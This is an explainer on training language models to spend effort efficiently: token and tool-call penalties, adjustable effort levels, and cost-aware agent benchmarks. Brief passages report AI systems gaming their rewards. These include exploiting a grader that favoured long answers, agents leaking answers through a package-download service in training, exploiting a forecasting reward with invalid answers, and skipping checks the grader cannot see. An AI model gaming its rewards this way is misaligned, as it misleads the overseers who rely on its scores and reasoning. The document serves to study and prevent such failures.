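Penalising a language model for long answers, or scoring agents on how few actions they take, also discourages effort, so the same mistakes are possible. A penalty that suits simple questions may be far too high for contract reviews, just as one λ didn't suit both HalfCheetah and Humanoid. A model penalised for every search before it has learned to search well may learn not to search. Developers can also use the same remedies, introducing the penalty once the model is competent and setting a minimum level of quality instead of guessing how large the penalty should be.

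How a penalty grows with effort affects whether it is best to act at all. The regulator's penalty grows with the square of the effort, so a small effort adds very little to it and the cart always moves a little. Each token usually costs the same, however few are used, so doing nothing can be the best choice, as it was in the $4 task with an expensive delay.

Robots and assistants differ most in what people can measure. A simulator reports a robot's exact speed at every step, but Fu and colleagues had to estimate its energy use from torque and joint speed. With an assistant, the provider can count every token but often can't tell whether the answer is right. A motionless robot is obviously failing, but an assistant can skip most of a contract and still produce a fluent review.

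This weakens the self-adjusting methods, which can enforce only the quality they measure. Suppose a developer sets a floor of 90% correct answers and uses a second model as the judge. If the judge passes every correct answer and half of the wrong ones, a model that is right 80% of the time appears to be right 90% of the time. The weight on quality then stops rising, and training goes on cutting effort wherever this doesn't lower the judge's pass rate. The developer could compensate by requiring a 95% pass rate, which corresponds to 90% correct answers with this judge. But the correction holds only while the judge's error rate stays the same, and training favours low-effort wrong answers that the judge passes.

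## Training a model to spend effort where it pays

Developers can include a penalty for effort in a language model's reward, as robot designers do. The model makes several attempts at each problem, and a grader scores every attempt. Reinforcement learning then makes attempts with above-average scores more likely and the rest less likely.

For mathematics, the grader can be a program that compares the final answer with a known one, and for code it can run tests. An attempt usually scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The simplest way to discourage waste is to subtract a fixed amount from that score for every token.

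### How a flat charge can teach a model to quit

Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point and every 1,000 tokens subtracts 0.01. On an easy problem that the model always solves, a 2,000-token answer scores 0.98 and a 10,000-token answer scores 0.90, so training favours the short one. On a hard problem that the model solves 10% of the time using 20,000 tokens, trying scores an average of 0.10 − 0.20 = −0.10. Quitting after 1,000 tokens scores −0.01, so training teaches the model to quit.

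The result changes if the grader subtracts the effort penalty only from correct answers. Trying then scores 0.10 × (1 − 0.20) = 0.08 on average, and quitting scores 0.

| What the model does | Charge on every answer | Charge on correct answers only |
|---|---|---|
| Works for 20,000 tokens, with a 10% chance of success | −0.10 | 0.08 |
| Quits after 1,000 tokens | −0.01 | 0 |

Quitting may be the right decision. At a charge of 0.01 per 1,000 tokens, a correct answer is worth 100,000 tokens, or $2 if a million tokens cost $20. A 10% chance of gaining $2 doesn't justify spending 40 cents. If a correct answer is worth $40, the matching charge is 0.0005 per 1,000 tokens, and trying scores about 0.09. But even with the right charge, a model that quits early in training gets no practice, like the robots that stood still.

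Penalising effort only when the answer is correct has the opposite fault, because failed attempts carry no penalty. Trying would earn more reward on average than quitting even if the chance of success were 1%, so the model never learns to recognise a hopeless task and report it.

A flat charge per token also distorts the comparison between attempts. If a model makes eight attempts at the hard problem, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. Their scores then differ only because of length, and training favours the shortest failure. GRPO, a widely used training method, makes this worse by dividing each score's distance from the group average by the group's standard deviation. Suppose four failures use 19,000 tokens each and four use 21,000. Their scores differ by only 0.02, but after the division the shorter failures get +1 and the longer ones get −1, the same as if four attempts had been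 right and four wrong.

*Beyond Penalizing Mistakes* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) identifies this division as the reason training often collapses when the grader penalizes wrong answers for their length. Penalizing only correct answers for length avoided that failure in the paper's tests, but training could still collapse if answers became too short. The paper's method also adjusts the strength of the penalty during training.

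### Comparing an answer with others to the same problem

Harder problems need longer answers, so a flat charge takes more from them. Arora and Zanette (2025), in *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, instead compare each correct answer with the model's other correct answers to the same problem. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

1 − *α* σ((length − mean length) / standard deviation)

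Here σ is an S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1, and *α* sets the strength of the penalty. With *α* = 0.2, a correct answer of average length scores 0.90, one a standard deviation longer scores 0.85, and one a standard deviation shorter scores 0.95. Even an extremely long correct answer scores at least 0.80, which is always higher than a wrong answer's score.

They trained a reasoning model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) for 100 rounds. On MATH, a set of competition problems, *α* = 0.1 cut the average answer from about 4,000 tokens to 2,800 and lowered accuracy by 1%. On AIME 2024, a harder competition, *α* = 0.2 cut the average answer from 14,000 tokens to 9,000 and lowered accuracy by 2%. When asked for 1 + 1, the original model reasoned for more than a page, while a trained one used only a few tokens.

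The penalty explains only part of the reduction, because training with *α* = 0 also shortened the answers. Compared with that version, *α* = 0.2 cut token use by 22% on AIME and by 77% on GSM8K, a set of primary-school problems. The penalty therefore had the most effect where the model had been using more tokens than it needed.

Arora and Zanette note that the makers of Kimi k1.5, a Chinese model, reported a similar penalty at about the same time, apparently without a way to adjust its strength. Being able to adjust it matters because a strong penalty can hurt performance. When Arora and Zanette set *α* to 0.4, answers shortened quickly and accuracy suffered more. In *DARTS* (2026), a larger length penalty lowered performance by 2% to 7% across tasks. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), the strongest penalty tested made answers much shorter but improved ability little.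 As the researchers weakened the penalty, performance rose and then levelled off, and they chose a value near where the levelling off began.

GRPO's division can make *α* useless for this purpose. If every attempt is correct and the scores spread evenly between 1 − *α* and 1, the shortest answer scores √3 (about 1.73) after the division, whatever the value of *α*. When Arora and Zanette included the division, length and accuracy both fell sharply, so they left it out.

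They also prove that their reward preserves accuracy, but only for an idealised model that can learn the right answer to every problem. The proof therefore doesn't cover problems at the edge of a real model's ability.

### Putting a token target in the prompt

A single penalty produces a single compromise between length and accuracy. Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, let the user choose the length by adding an instruction such as "Think for 1,024 tokens" to the problem. During training they picked targets at random between 100 and 4,000 tokens and used the reward

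(1 if correct, otherwise 0) − 0.0003 × |target − length|

A correct answer that is 1,000 tokens longer or shorter than the target scores 0.7. If the target is 3,000 tokens and the model solves the problem in 1,000, the answer scores 0.4, but the model can raise the score to 1 by padding the answer to 3,000 tokens.

A second version treats the target as a maximum. A wrong answer scores 0, and a correct one scores

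*α*(target − length) + 0.5, kept between 0 and 1

With *α* = 0.0003 again, a correct answer scores 0.5 at the target length, 0.8 if it is 1,000 tokens under and 0.2 if it is 1,000 over. The model now scores higher for finishing early, but only if its answer is correct.

Aggarwal and Welleck tested both versions on a small, 1.5-billion-parameter model. The average answer length was within about 3% of the target in mathematics and within 20% to 40% in other subjects. Individual answers may have missed by more, since long and short ones cancel out in an average. The exact version scored about 1% below the same model trained without targets. The maximum version matched that model, often using as few as half the tokens of the exact version. At 512 and 1,024 tokens, both versions scored 20 to 25 percentage points higher than a method that cuts reasoning off at the limit, because they had learned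 to fit a whole solution within it.

Commercial developers adopted the idea quickly. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) describes training the model for about 300 steps with the exact reward and about 100 with the maximum one, using targets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens. However, a token target requires somebody to know how many tokens a problem needs, and users seldom do.

### Charging less on hard problems

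The grader can estimate a problem's difficulty from how often the model solves it. If seven of eight attempts succeed, the problem is easy for this model and long answers are probably wasteful. If only one succeeds, the model may need to use as much effort as it can.

*Fast on the Easy, Deep on the Hard* (2025) uses a length penalty designed to be weaker on hard problems. It reports that a model with 7 billion parameters could still solve primary-school problems after its reasoning was shortened by 90%. It also warns that accuracy collapses once answers become shorter than the model needs, and that a smaller model reaches that point sooner.

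Success rates measure difficulty but not importance. A model may get a simple dosage calculation right 98% of the time, so the task would count as "easy" and receive the full penalty, even though the errors in the remaining 2% could injure somebody. A developer has to exempt such tasks separately.

### Charging for tool calls

Agents can also waste searches and program runs. *OTC* (2025) rewards a model for correct answers that take few tool calls, and reports up to 73.1% fewer calls with comparable accuracy. The later version of the paper, *Acting Less is Reasoning More! Teaching Language Model to Act Efficiently*, measures "tool productivity", the number of correct answers divided by the number of tool calls.

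Like tokens per success, that measure can improve while answers get worse. *AdaTIR* (Fang and Sun, 2026) compares OTC with an ordinary tool-using model on AIME 2025. OTC cut tool calls from 2.3 to 1.1 per problem and raised productivity by 80%, but accuracy fell from 23.3% to 20.0%. The competition has 30 questions, so the fall is apparently a single question and could be chance.

Fang and Sun charge for tool calls only when the answer is correct and the model solves more than 20% of its attempts at the problem. Their charge is

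λ sin(π/2 × calls / maximum calls)

If the maximum is four tool calls, one call incurs 38% of the full penalty, two incur 71% and four incur 100%. The first call adds the most to the penalty, which encourages the model to manage without any tools. Fang and Sun also score correctness and efficiency separately before combining them, and limit the efficiency score so that it can't outweigh correctness. Without that limit, when nearly all attempts are correct, training could discourage correct answers just for using more tools than average.

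The table compares a model with 7 billion parameters trained with and without this charge.

| Test | Accuracy without charge | Accuracy with charge | Calls without charge | Calls with charge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 91.0% | 92.8% | 0.83 | 0.02 |
| AMC 23 | 74.7% | 72.3% | 1.44 | 1.02 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.8% | 37.1% | 2.02 | 1.45 |
| AIME 2025 | 27.1% | 27.3% | 2.01 | 1.57 |

The model almost stopped using tools on the easiest test but kept most of its tool calls on the hardest. When neither model could use tools, it scored 4.8 points higher on AIME 2024 than the model trained with no penalty for tool calls, so it had learned to do more of the work itself.

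That is welcome in arithmetic but riskier with searches, because a model that answers from memory may give last year's deadline for a grant. Fang and Sun report that in preliminary tests on search questions, their model answered from memory when the question was common knowledge and searched only when necessary. A developer would still have to test this on facts that change.

### One model with several effort settings

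In *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the Chinese company DeepSeek describes how it trained a single model to work at different effort levels. A line at the start of the model's instructions sets the level, from 1 to 100. The model attempts each problem several times at each of a few levels. The grader compares attempts only with others at the same level, so a long answer at high effort isn't compared with a short one at low effort.

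The grader subtracts a length penalty from each attempt's score:

penalty = the smaller of *C* and *k*(*b*) × reasoning tokens / reference length

where *b* is the effort level, *C* is the largest possible penalty and

*k*(*b*) = *k*₀ e^(−(*b* − *b*ₘᵢₙ)/*τ*)

Raising the effort level by *τ* cuts the penalty per token by 63%. DeepSeek chose this exponential form because the benefit of further reasoning often shrinks exponentially too. If the benefit of one more token is proportional to e^(−length/*s*), the best length rises by *s*/*τ* tokens for each extra point of effort. With *s* = 10,000 and *τ* = 25, for example, moving from 50 to 75 would add 10,000 tokens. DeepSeek presents this as an approximation.

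The maximum penalty reduces the incentive to quit. With a maximum of 0.05 in the earlier example, trying would score 0.10 − 0.05 = 0.05 and quitting would still score −0.01. The drawback is that tokens after the first 5,000 would add nothing to the penalty.

DeepSeek's customers choose between low, high and max, which correspond to levels 50, 75 and 100. The company also tested lower levels.

| Test | Score at effort 25 | Score at effort 100 |
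|---|---|---|
| Average of eight reasoning tests | 67.1% | 76.3% |
| MathArena Apex, very hard mathematics | 25.3% | 65.6% |
| DeepSWE, software engineering | 66.0% | 74.2% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line jobs | 82.4% | 90.6% |

The highest level used about 2.5 times as many output tokens as the lowest. Levels between 60 and 80 achieved most of the gain with less than half the tokens used at the maximum. The last step up to 100 made agents' runs 1.6 to 1.8 times as long for little improvement, and DeepSeek recommends it only for the hardest tasks.

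The effort setting controls length more reliably than quality. When DeepSeek ran the model in three different coding tools, a higher level always produced more tokens, but accuracy often stalled or dipped at intermediate levels. On Terminal-Bench, where scores were already high, the choice of tool mattered at least as much as the effort level.

Reflection, another developer, uses a similar design. According to its *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam receives an effort level and a penalty proportional to length, and it gets no reward for a correct answer after its budget runs out. *Budget Internalization* (2026) reports that training with a single fixed budget raises accuracy within that budget but reduces how much the model can gain from a larger one. Training at several levels avoids this problem.

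### What goes wrong and how it shows

Early stopping is the easiest failure to detect, because accuracy falls along with length. The *Athena-Brain Technical Report* (2026) compared limits of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens in training a robot-control model, and found that the smallest badly damaged complex reasoning. The developers chose 16,000, which made answers only moderately longer. Removing the length penalty entirely can leave reasoning unfinished. In *StartLux-Decision* (2026), accuracy on decisions that needed calculation was 52.9% with a 512-token budget and 61.7% with no length penalty. But without the penalty, about a third of the reasoning hit the 4,096-token limit before finishing, compared with a tenth under the 3,072-token budget that the developers adopted.

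The training software can also favour short answers by accident. DeepSeek's system starts learning from whichever attempts finish first, and in the early stages these are mostly short. The company discards some of them so that the model doesn't become biased towards short answers.

Skipped checks are harder to spot. If a grader looks only at the final answer, a check earns credit only when it changes that answer. Suppose a 2,000-token check corrects one answer in 200. It adds 0.005 to the average score, but the charge used earlier subtracts 0.02, so training removes the check. Skipping it is fine for homework but not for a contract, where one mistake can cost thousands of dollars. The sign of this problem is that the model runs fewer tests and looks up fewer sources while its measured accuracy stays level.

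A model can also shift its work to steps that aren't penalized. DeepSeek's penalty counts only reasoning tokens, but Bai and colleagues found that rereading text is the largest expense in coding agents. An agent under such a penalty could think less and open more files. DeepSeek trains teams of agents with a different penalty, based on the longest chain of steps that must happen in sequence. If three agents each work for ten minutes in parallel, the penalty covers ten minutes, not thirty. The reward also includes a bonus for delegating. On one programming test, teams produced near-perfect programs in 30.0% of runs after eight hours, compared with 20.4% for a single agent. That comparison holds time constant, but not spending. Developers can detect shifted work by checking whether total spending falls along with the item they penalize.

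Averages can hide losses on rare, hard cases. If 2% of requests are hard and accuracy on them falls from 50% to 10%, overall accuracy falls by only 0.8 points. Reducing effort can also hurt performance on some tasks far more than on others. In DeepSeek's results, lowering the effort level from 100 to 25 reduces the score by 40 points on MathArena Apex but by only 1.3 on a set of graduate-level science questions.

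Some graders instead reward long answers. *Zero Reinforcement Learning Towards General Domains* (2025) trained a model on general questions without a length penalty. The final answers grew rapidly while the reasoning before them stayed about the same length, which the researchers interpreted as the model exploiting a grader that gave long answers higher scores. With a penalty, the reasoning grew and the answers were shorter than without one. A developer can test a grader for this bias by adding empty sentences to a good answer and checking whether its score rises.

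A length penalty would strengthen the incentive to cheat, because a copied answer takes fewer tokens than a genuine solution. DeepSeek often caught agents exploiting faults in the training environment, including one that leaked answers through a service for downloading software packages.

### Whether people can still follow the reasoning

Developers read a model's reasoning to find out why it made a mistake or whether it cheated. A length penalty could make this harder, because it rewards the model equally for dropping a redundant calculation and for dropping a phrase that helps a reader see which calculation comes next.

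There is little direct evidence. Aggarwal and Welleck observe that cutting reasoning off partway makes it harder for users to interpret, but they are describing a hard cut-off rather than a model that has learned to be brief. *Schoenfeld's Anatomy of Mathematical Reasoning by Language Models* (2025) notes that very little research had examined how efficiency training changes the pattern of a model's reasoning and compares several such methods with ordinary reasoning models.

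Shorter reasoning also seems easier to follow in some cases. Few people would prefer a page of working on 1 + 1. In an example from Fang and Sun, the ordinary model sends an equation to a program, gets an error, runs an irrelevant search and gives a wrong answer, while the model trained to use fewer tools solves the equation line by line. Researchers chose both examples to illustrate their methods, and neither measures how well people understand the reasoning. A better test would be to plant errors in reasoning from before and after training, then compare how many errors reviewers find and how long they take.

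### A training procedure

The order of the steps matters. *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning* (2025) applied the same length penalty to an early and a late version of a small model that was learning to multiply a row of numbers. Training failed on the early version, but the late version, which could already produce correct answers of medium length, became both accurate and fast.

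1. **Train for ability first.** Use no charge until accuracy on hard problems levels off. Before going on, check that the model already produces some correct short answers, since training can only favour what the model sometimes does.
2. **Count all the spending.** Put reasoning, written answers, tool calls and reread text into one figure. Compare it with the actual bill for a sample of jobs.
3. **Test the grader.** Give it padded answers, confident wrong answers and answers that skip a required check. Correct it if any of them scores as well as a good, concise answer.
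4. **Calculate the charge on paper.** Base it on what a correct answer is worth, then work out the scores for trying and for quitting on a hard problem. If quitting wins where a person would want the model to go on, lower the charge, limit the total or charge only correct answers. Include some impossible tasks, and reward the model for saying early that it can't do them.
5. **Introduce the charge gradually.** Train at several effort levels and compare attempts only within a level. Every few rounds, look separately at easy and hard problems, at the length of right and wrong answers, and at how often the model runs checks. If accuracy on hard problems drops, go back to the last good version and use a weaker charge.
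6. **Compare the result with a model that had the same training and no charge.** A comparison with the original model would credit the charge with savings that ordinary training also produces. Measure quality and total cost at every effort level, in each of the tools that customers use.
7. **Have people read the reasoning.** Run the planted-error test at the lowest effort level as well as the highest. If reviewers miss more errors than before, exempt short explanations from the charge or weaken it, and repeat the test.

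## Testing whether an agent spends well

A developer who has trained a model to economise needs to test how much it spends as well as whether it succeeds. Most benchmarks measure only success, so an agent that always buys the most expensive help looks better than one that buys it only when necessary.

### Reporting cost beside accuracy

Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2024) showed in *AI Agents That Matter* how much waste a ranking by accuracy can hide. They tested three elaborate agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 short programming problems. These agents debugged their own code, reflected on their failures or explored alternative solutions. The researchers compared them with a very simple method, which asked the same model again, up to five times and with slightly more randomness each time, until the program passed the example tests supplied with the problem.

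The simple method was about as accurate as the best elaborate agent. Two of the elaborate agents cost over 50% more, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Another simple method started with a small, cheap model and moved to a larger one whenever a program failed a test. It was more accurate than one version of an elaborate agent, at less than half the cost. Retrying works well here because it can stop once a program passes the example tests. Kapoor and colleagues accept that the elaborate methods may help on harder programming tasks.

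"AI Agents That Matter" recommends plotting accuracy against cost to find the Pareto frontier, which consists of the agents that no other agent or mixture of agents beats at the same cost. Suppose agent A solves 60% of tasks at $1 each and agent B solves 90% at $4. A developer who sends a random third of the tasks to A and the rest to B can expect to solve 80% at an average cost of $3. An agent that solves 70% at $3 is therefore a poor choice, even though it is more accurate than A and cheaper than B.

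A test meant for people choosing a product should report cost in dollars. Mistral promoted a model with a chart that used the number of parameters active for each token as a stand-in for cost. On that chart, Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B looked about as cheap as Meta's Llama 2 13B, but in June 2024 one hosting company charged twice as much for Mixtral. Dollar figures go out of date, so a test should also report token counts, which let readers recalculate the cost at current prices.

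### How often higher effort failed to help

*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) measured cost and accuracy on a much larger scale. It tested nine models on nine benchmarks covering coding, web browsing, science and customer service, in 21,730 runs that cost about $40,000. The most expensive option was on the frontier of cost and accuracy in only one benchmark. In web browsing, one combination of model and software cost $1,577 and another $171, though their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

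The researchers also ran four of the models at two effort levels each. In 21 of the 36 comparisons, higher effort produced equal or lower accuracy. The abstract says higher effort reduced accuracy in most runs, but this overstates the result because the 21 include ties. The models date from 2025, and "high" gave Anthropic's models only 4,096 tokens for reasoning. A more recent experiment, *An Experimental Design Approach to Evaluating Agentic AI's Autonomous Model Discovery* (2026), found a similar pattern in two agents. Higher effort clearly increased token use but improved only some measures of quality.

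Liu (2026), in *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, recalculated the leaderboard's costs from the published logs and found an error. Two layers of software had often logged the same model call, and the program that totalled the bill counted both entries. The listed total was exactly double the true cost in 70 of 134 runs and correct in 46. One run listed at $149.98 had cost $74.99.

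The double counting inflated some agents' costs more than others', so it could have changed their ranking by cost. The maintainers confirmed the error and added a warning, but they had not recalculated the costs by early November 2026. The error doesn't affect the 21 comparisons, which concern accuracy, but claims about which agents are on the frontier need rechecking.

Liu also found that the grader had skipped about half of a general-purpose agent's conversations with airline customers and recorded them as failures. Grading those conversations closed a 13-point gap between that agent and one designed for the benchmark. This error may have affected some of the effort comparisons.

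### Tasks with opposite right answers

*EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tests whether an agent can tell when a task justifies more spending, which a plot of cost against accuracy doesn't show. It gives agents 304 tasks, each with a budget and a price for every tool. A search of local documents costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a web search 70, a deep-research tool 260 and calling a human 520.

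The benchmark defines the utility of a run that spends *C* as follows, where *R* is the reward for a correct answer and λ is the price of effort:

- *R* − λ*C* if the answer is correct and within budget
- −λ*C* if it is wrong but within budget
- −∞ if the run exceeds the budget

Two of the tasks need opposite decisions. In one, the agent must identify the comics brand that a song on a 1977 album refers to, and the local documents don't contain the answer. In the other, it must identify who introduced a 14th-century notation system, and the answer is in a local document. The table shows the utility of two fixed policies if *R* is 1,000 and λ is 1.

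| Policy | Album question, budget 480 | Notation question, budget 90 |
|---|---|---|
| Search locally, then answer or give up | Gives up after 82 units: −82 | Correct for 82 units: 918 |
| Buy deep research | Correct for 322 units: 678 | Correct for 364 units, over budget: −∞ |

GPT-5.4 searched locally and on the web for the album question, then gave up after spending 228 units. It would have done better to give up sooner or to pay for deep research.

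The full benchmark contains 115 questions that require deep research and 72 that a cheap search can answer. Another 107 test whether the agent pays for a stronger model only when a cheap one would fail. The remaining ten have a false premise, so the agent should look for evidence and then report that it can't support an answer.

Wu and colleagues put the 222 deep-research and model-choice tasks in an "upgrade" group and the other 82 in a "saving" group. They report the lower of an agent's two group scores, because the overall average rewards agents that always spend. To show this, they wrote scripts that follow fixed policies and can see the correct answers. The table compares these scripts with three models that call the tools through an API. A run succeeds only if the agent answers correctly, consults any evidence the task requires, and stays within budget.

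| Agent | Upgrade group | Saving group | All tasks | Worse group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Script that escalates first | 100% | 12% | 76.3% | 12.2% |
| Script that escalates and retries | 100% | 0% | 73.0% | 0.0% |
| Script that tries cheap tools first | 24% | 34% | 26.6% | 23.9% |
| Claude Sonnet | 30% | 7% | 24.0% | 7.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 22% | 6% | 17.4% | 6.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 4% | 5% | 3.9% | 3.6% |

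The first script succeeds on all 222 upgrade tasks but only 10 of the 82 saving tasks, for an overall score of 76.3% (232 of 304). The worse-group score exposes the failure on saving tasks but still misses some waste. In 53 of the upgrade tasks, the cheap model would have been enough, but the budget also covers the stronger one, so the scripts get full marks even though they overspend.

The models can't be ranked against scripts that know the answers, but their failures show two ways of spending badly. On tasks where each search used little of the budget, Sonnet went over budget 74% of the time and Gemini 99%. GPT-5.4 made the opposite mistake, often giving up or guessing. It spent the least per task, 97 units on average, but about 2,500 units per success, compared with about 860 for Sonnet.

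Wu and colleagues then varied the budget to see whether it affected the agents' decisions. Answering a deep-research question takes about 322 units. On the 115 questions that needed deep research, GPT-5.4 never used it with a budget of 202, used it once with 370, and used it three times with 644, a rise from 0% to only 3%. With a larger budget, Gemini's unnecessary use of deep research rose from 1.4% to 19.4% on questions whose answers were already in the ordinary search results.

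The prices are in invented units, so these results can't predict an actual bill. But the cost ranking of good and bad choices is fairly robust. When the researchers randomly changed every price by up to a factor of three, whichever of the better and worse choices had been cheaper stayed cheaper in at least 99.9% of cases. The ten false-premise tasks are too few to conclude much from about when agents stop, since each one changes the score by ten points. Each model also attempted each task only once in the main test.

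Results from different interfaces aren't comparable either. Claude Code with Opus 4.8 scored 54% on the upgrade group and 96% on the saving group, but it worked with files and saw a different price list. The researchers estimated its effort afterwards from running time and file changes, so its scores measure whether it completed the tasks, not whether it chose economical tools.

CostBench, a 2025 benchmark that Wu and colleagues describe as the closest earlier work, tests how well agents plan when tool prices change. It offers some tools that perform a single step and others that combine several. Suppose three single steps cost 10 each and a tool that does all three costs 25. The agent should use the combined tool, but if that tool's price rises to 35 before the agent uses it, the agent should switch to the single steps.

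Sometimes spending well means paying to build something reusable. *Agent in a Bottle* gives agents millions of similar items to process and a budget too small to send each one to the model, so the agent has to create a cheaper method, such as a program or a small trained model. On a task judging how well products matched shoppers' searches, Claude Opus 5 spent $26.28 and scored 0.499. Sending every item to the model would have cost an estimated $17,273 and scored about 0.609. Across all tasks, 31 of 60 runs did worse than a fixed script that used the same number of tokens to train a small model, so the agents' own spending decisions often added nothing.

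### Forecasting the rest of the bill

In their BAGEN study, Lin and colleagues found that models underestimate how much more they will spend, and also scored how precise the forecasts were. Models gave each forecast as a range unless they declared the task impossible. The researchers used recorded runs to keep the tokens used for forecasting separate from those used for the task.

In runs that succeeded, a range that contained the true remaining spending scored

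1 − (width of the range / true remaining spending)

or zero if this was negative. Other ranges scored zero. If 1,000 tokens remained, a forecast of 900 to 1,200 would score 0.7 and one of 500 to 1,400 would score 0.1. A forecast of 600 to 900 would score nothing. The formula therefore gives no credit for a range so wide that it is useless.

Models that solved more tasks weren't reliably better at forecasting. On software faults, Claude Opus 4.7 fixed the most, Gemini 3.1 Pro was best at predicting whether a run would succeed, and GPT-5.2 Instant's ranges contained the true figure most often, though only 44% of the time.

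The savings from ending a run as soon as the model predicts that the task is impossible varied widely between models, as the table shows. A false alarm is a prediction of "impossible" in a run that later succeeded.

| Model | Tokens saved in failed runs | False alarms, as a share of forecasts in successful runs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 64.1% | 6.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 55.7% | 2.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.6% | 3.3% |
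| Qwen3 235B | 38.8% | 4.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 28.2% | 2.2% |

A single false alarm ends a run, so the chance of wrongly stopping a long run is higher than these percentages. Whether stopping early is worthwhile depends on the value of a success. Suppose 30% of jobs fail, at a cost of $6 each, and early stopping saves half of that, an average of 90 cents across all jobs. If false alarms lower the success rate by two percentage points and a success is worth $40, they cost 80 cents per job. The net gain is ten cents per job, before the cost of the forecasts.

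Training improved some forecasts much more than others. Lin and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on examples from a box-pushing puzzle. Its accuracy at predicting whether a run would succeed rose from 25.5% to about 90%. After further training by reinforcement learning, the ranges it predicted contained the true remaining spending 47% of the time, up from 10.5%. Reinforcement learning without the examples failed, as the model either answered "impossible" every time or exploited the reward with answers in an invalid format.

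Models trained on one kind of task kept only 17% to 36% of their forecasting score when tested on another, so a developer should test forecasts on the product's own tasks.

### Scoring actions against a human baseline

A test can also use human performance as the standard for efficiency. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of simple video games with no instructions, so a player has to discover the controls and the goal by trying things. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* scores each completed level as

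(human actions / agent's actions)², up to a maximum of 1.15

The human figure is the median among first-time players. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the median person scores 0.25. Later levels are harder and count for more, with level 5 weighted five times as much as level 1. Here is an invented game with five levels.

| Level and weight | Human actions | Agent's actions | Level score | Weighted score |
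|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 20 | 16 | 1.15 (capped from 1.56) | 2.30 |
| 3 | 30 | 60 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 40 | 50 | 0.64 | 2.56 |
| 5 | 50 | Not completed | 0 | 0 |

The weighted scores add up to 6.61. Dividing by the total weight of 15 gives a game score of 44%. An agent that completes only the first four levels can't score more than 10/15, or 66.7%, however efficiently it plays.

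An agent's score depends heavily on the human baseline. ARC Prize originally compared agents with the second-best person on each level, but now uses the median person. According to ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3*, the old baseline made luck too important, because one unlucky early choice could dominate a player's score. If the second-best person took 10 actions and the median person took 14, an agent that took 14 would have scored 51% under the old rule and 100% under the new one.

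Frontier models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026. By September, GPT-6 Astra had nearly perfect results, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. ARC Prize tested it with two kinds of software. The standard version carried forward only the notes the model selected, while the other also preserved the model's earlier reasoning.

| Effort level | Score, notes only | Cost, notes only | Score, reasoning preserved | Cost, reasoning preserved |
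|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Xhigh | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Max | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

Higher effort cost less here because the model solved the games in fewer actions, so it needed fewer calls and fewer tokens in total. Medium effort cost more than max and scored worse. Preserving the reasoning had an even larger effect than raising the effort level. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a similar, earlier result from OpenAI in July, when retaining reasoning and compacting long conversations tripled GPT-5.6 Sol's score.

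The latest results came out on 4 December 2026. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% with software of the second kind. The winner of the separate ARC-AGI-3 competition, whose entries can run offline, scored 72.56%. Frontier models have little room left to improve on this test, but it can still show differences in cost.

### What counting actions misses

ARC-AGI-3 measures efficiency by counting only moves that affect the game, so a good score doesn't mean the agent was cheap to run. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that internal computation and delay carry no penalty, so an agent could reason for an hour to save one move. Astra's results come from a set of 55 games, according to *Schema* (2026). If each total covers one pass through the set, Astra at max effort cost about $475 per game with notes only and $315 with its reasoning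 preserved.

This way of counting suits work in which actions are expensive or hard to undo, such as laboratory experiments or emails to customers. It suits contract review less well, because reading another clause is harmless and often useful. An agent that doubled its actions to check everything would lose three quarters of its score on a level. Yet in the logs Kapoor and colleagues analysed, agents that explicitly checked their results were 13% to 87% more likely to succeed. Checking may not have caused all of that difference, since agents may find it easier to check work that is already going well.

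Counting actions also gives opening a file the same weight as deleting a folder. Success scores have the same weakness. Kapoor and colleagues note that web benchmarks give a zero both to an agent that declines to answer and to one that leaks a user's credit card details.

Judging an agent's efficiency by its recorded actions can mislead, because the record may include the grader's actions. Liu examined 2,334 airline records and found that 68% listed the grader's actions among the agent's own. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, but the record showed the complete correct sequence of actions.

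### A test procedure

A developer can combine these methods to test a product on its own tasks. The steps below use a contract-review tool as the example.

1. Pair easy tasks with hard ones. For each contract in which a quick read finds every problem, include a similar one in which a serious problem is hidden in a schedule. Add some that nobody can review fully because a page is missing. Word the requests alike so that the agent has to discover the difference.
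2. Include simple policies for comparison. Run one version that always does the minimum, one that always does the maximum and one that merely retries. If a mixture of these gives the same quality for less money, the agent's own decisions aren't helping.
3. Draw the performance-cost curve. Run every effort level on the same contracts, more than once, and plot quality against total cost. With 100 contracts, a measured accuracy of 50% could easily be ten points too high or too low, so don't pay for a three-point gain until more tests confirm it. *DeltaSelect* (2026) offers a way to choose the most informative tasks when the developer can't afford a full benchmark.
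4. Vary the budget. Set one limit below the cost of solving the hard tasks and at least two above it. A good agent should start solving the hard tasks once it can afford to, without spending more on the easy ones. When the limit is too low, it should explain what it couldn't do.
5. Ask for forecasts. Replay some of the runs and have the model estimate the remaining cost at several points. Record how much early stopping would save and how many successful jobs it would end.
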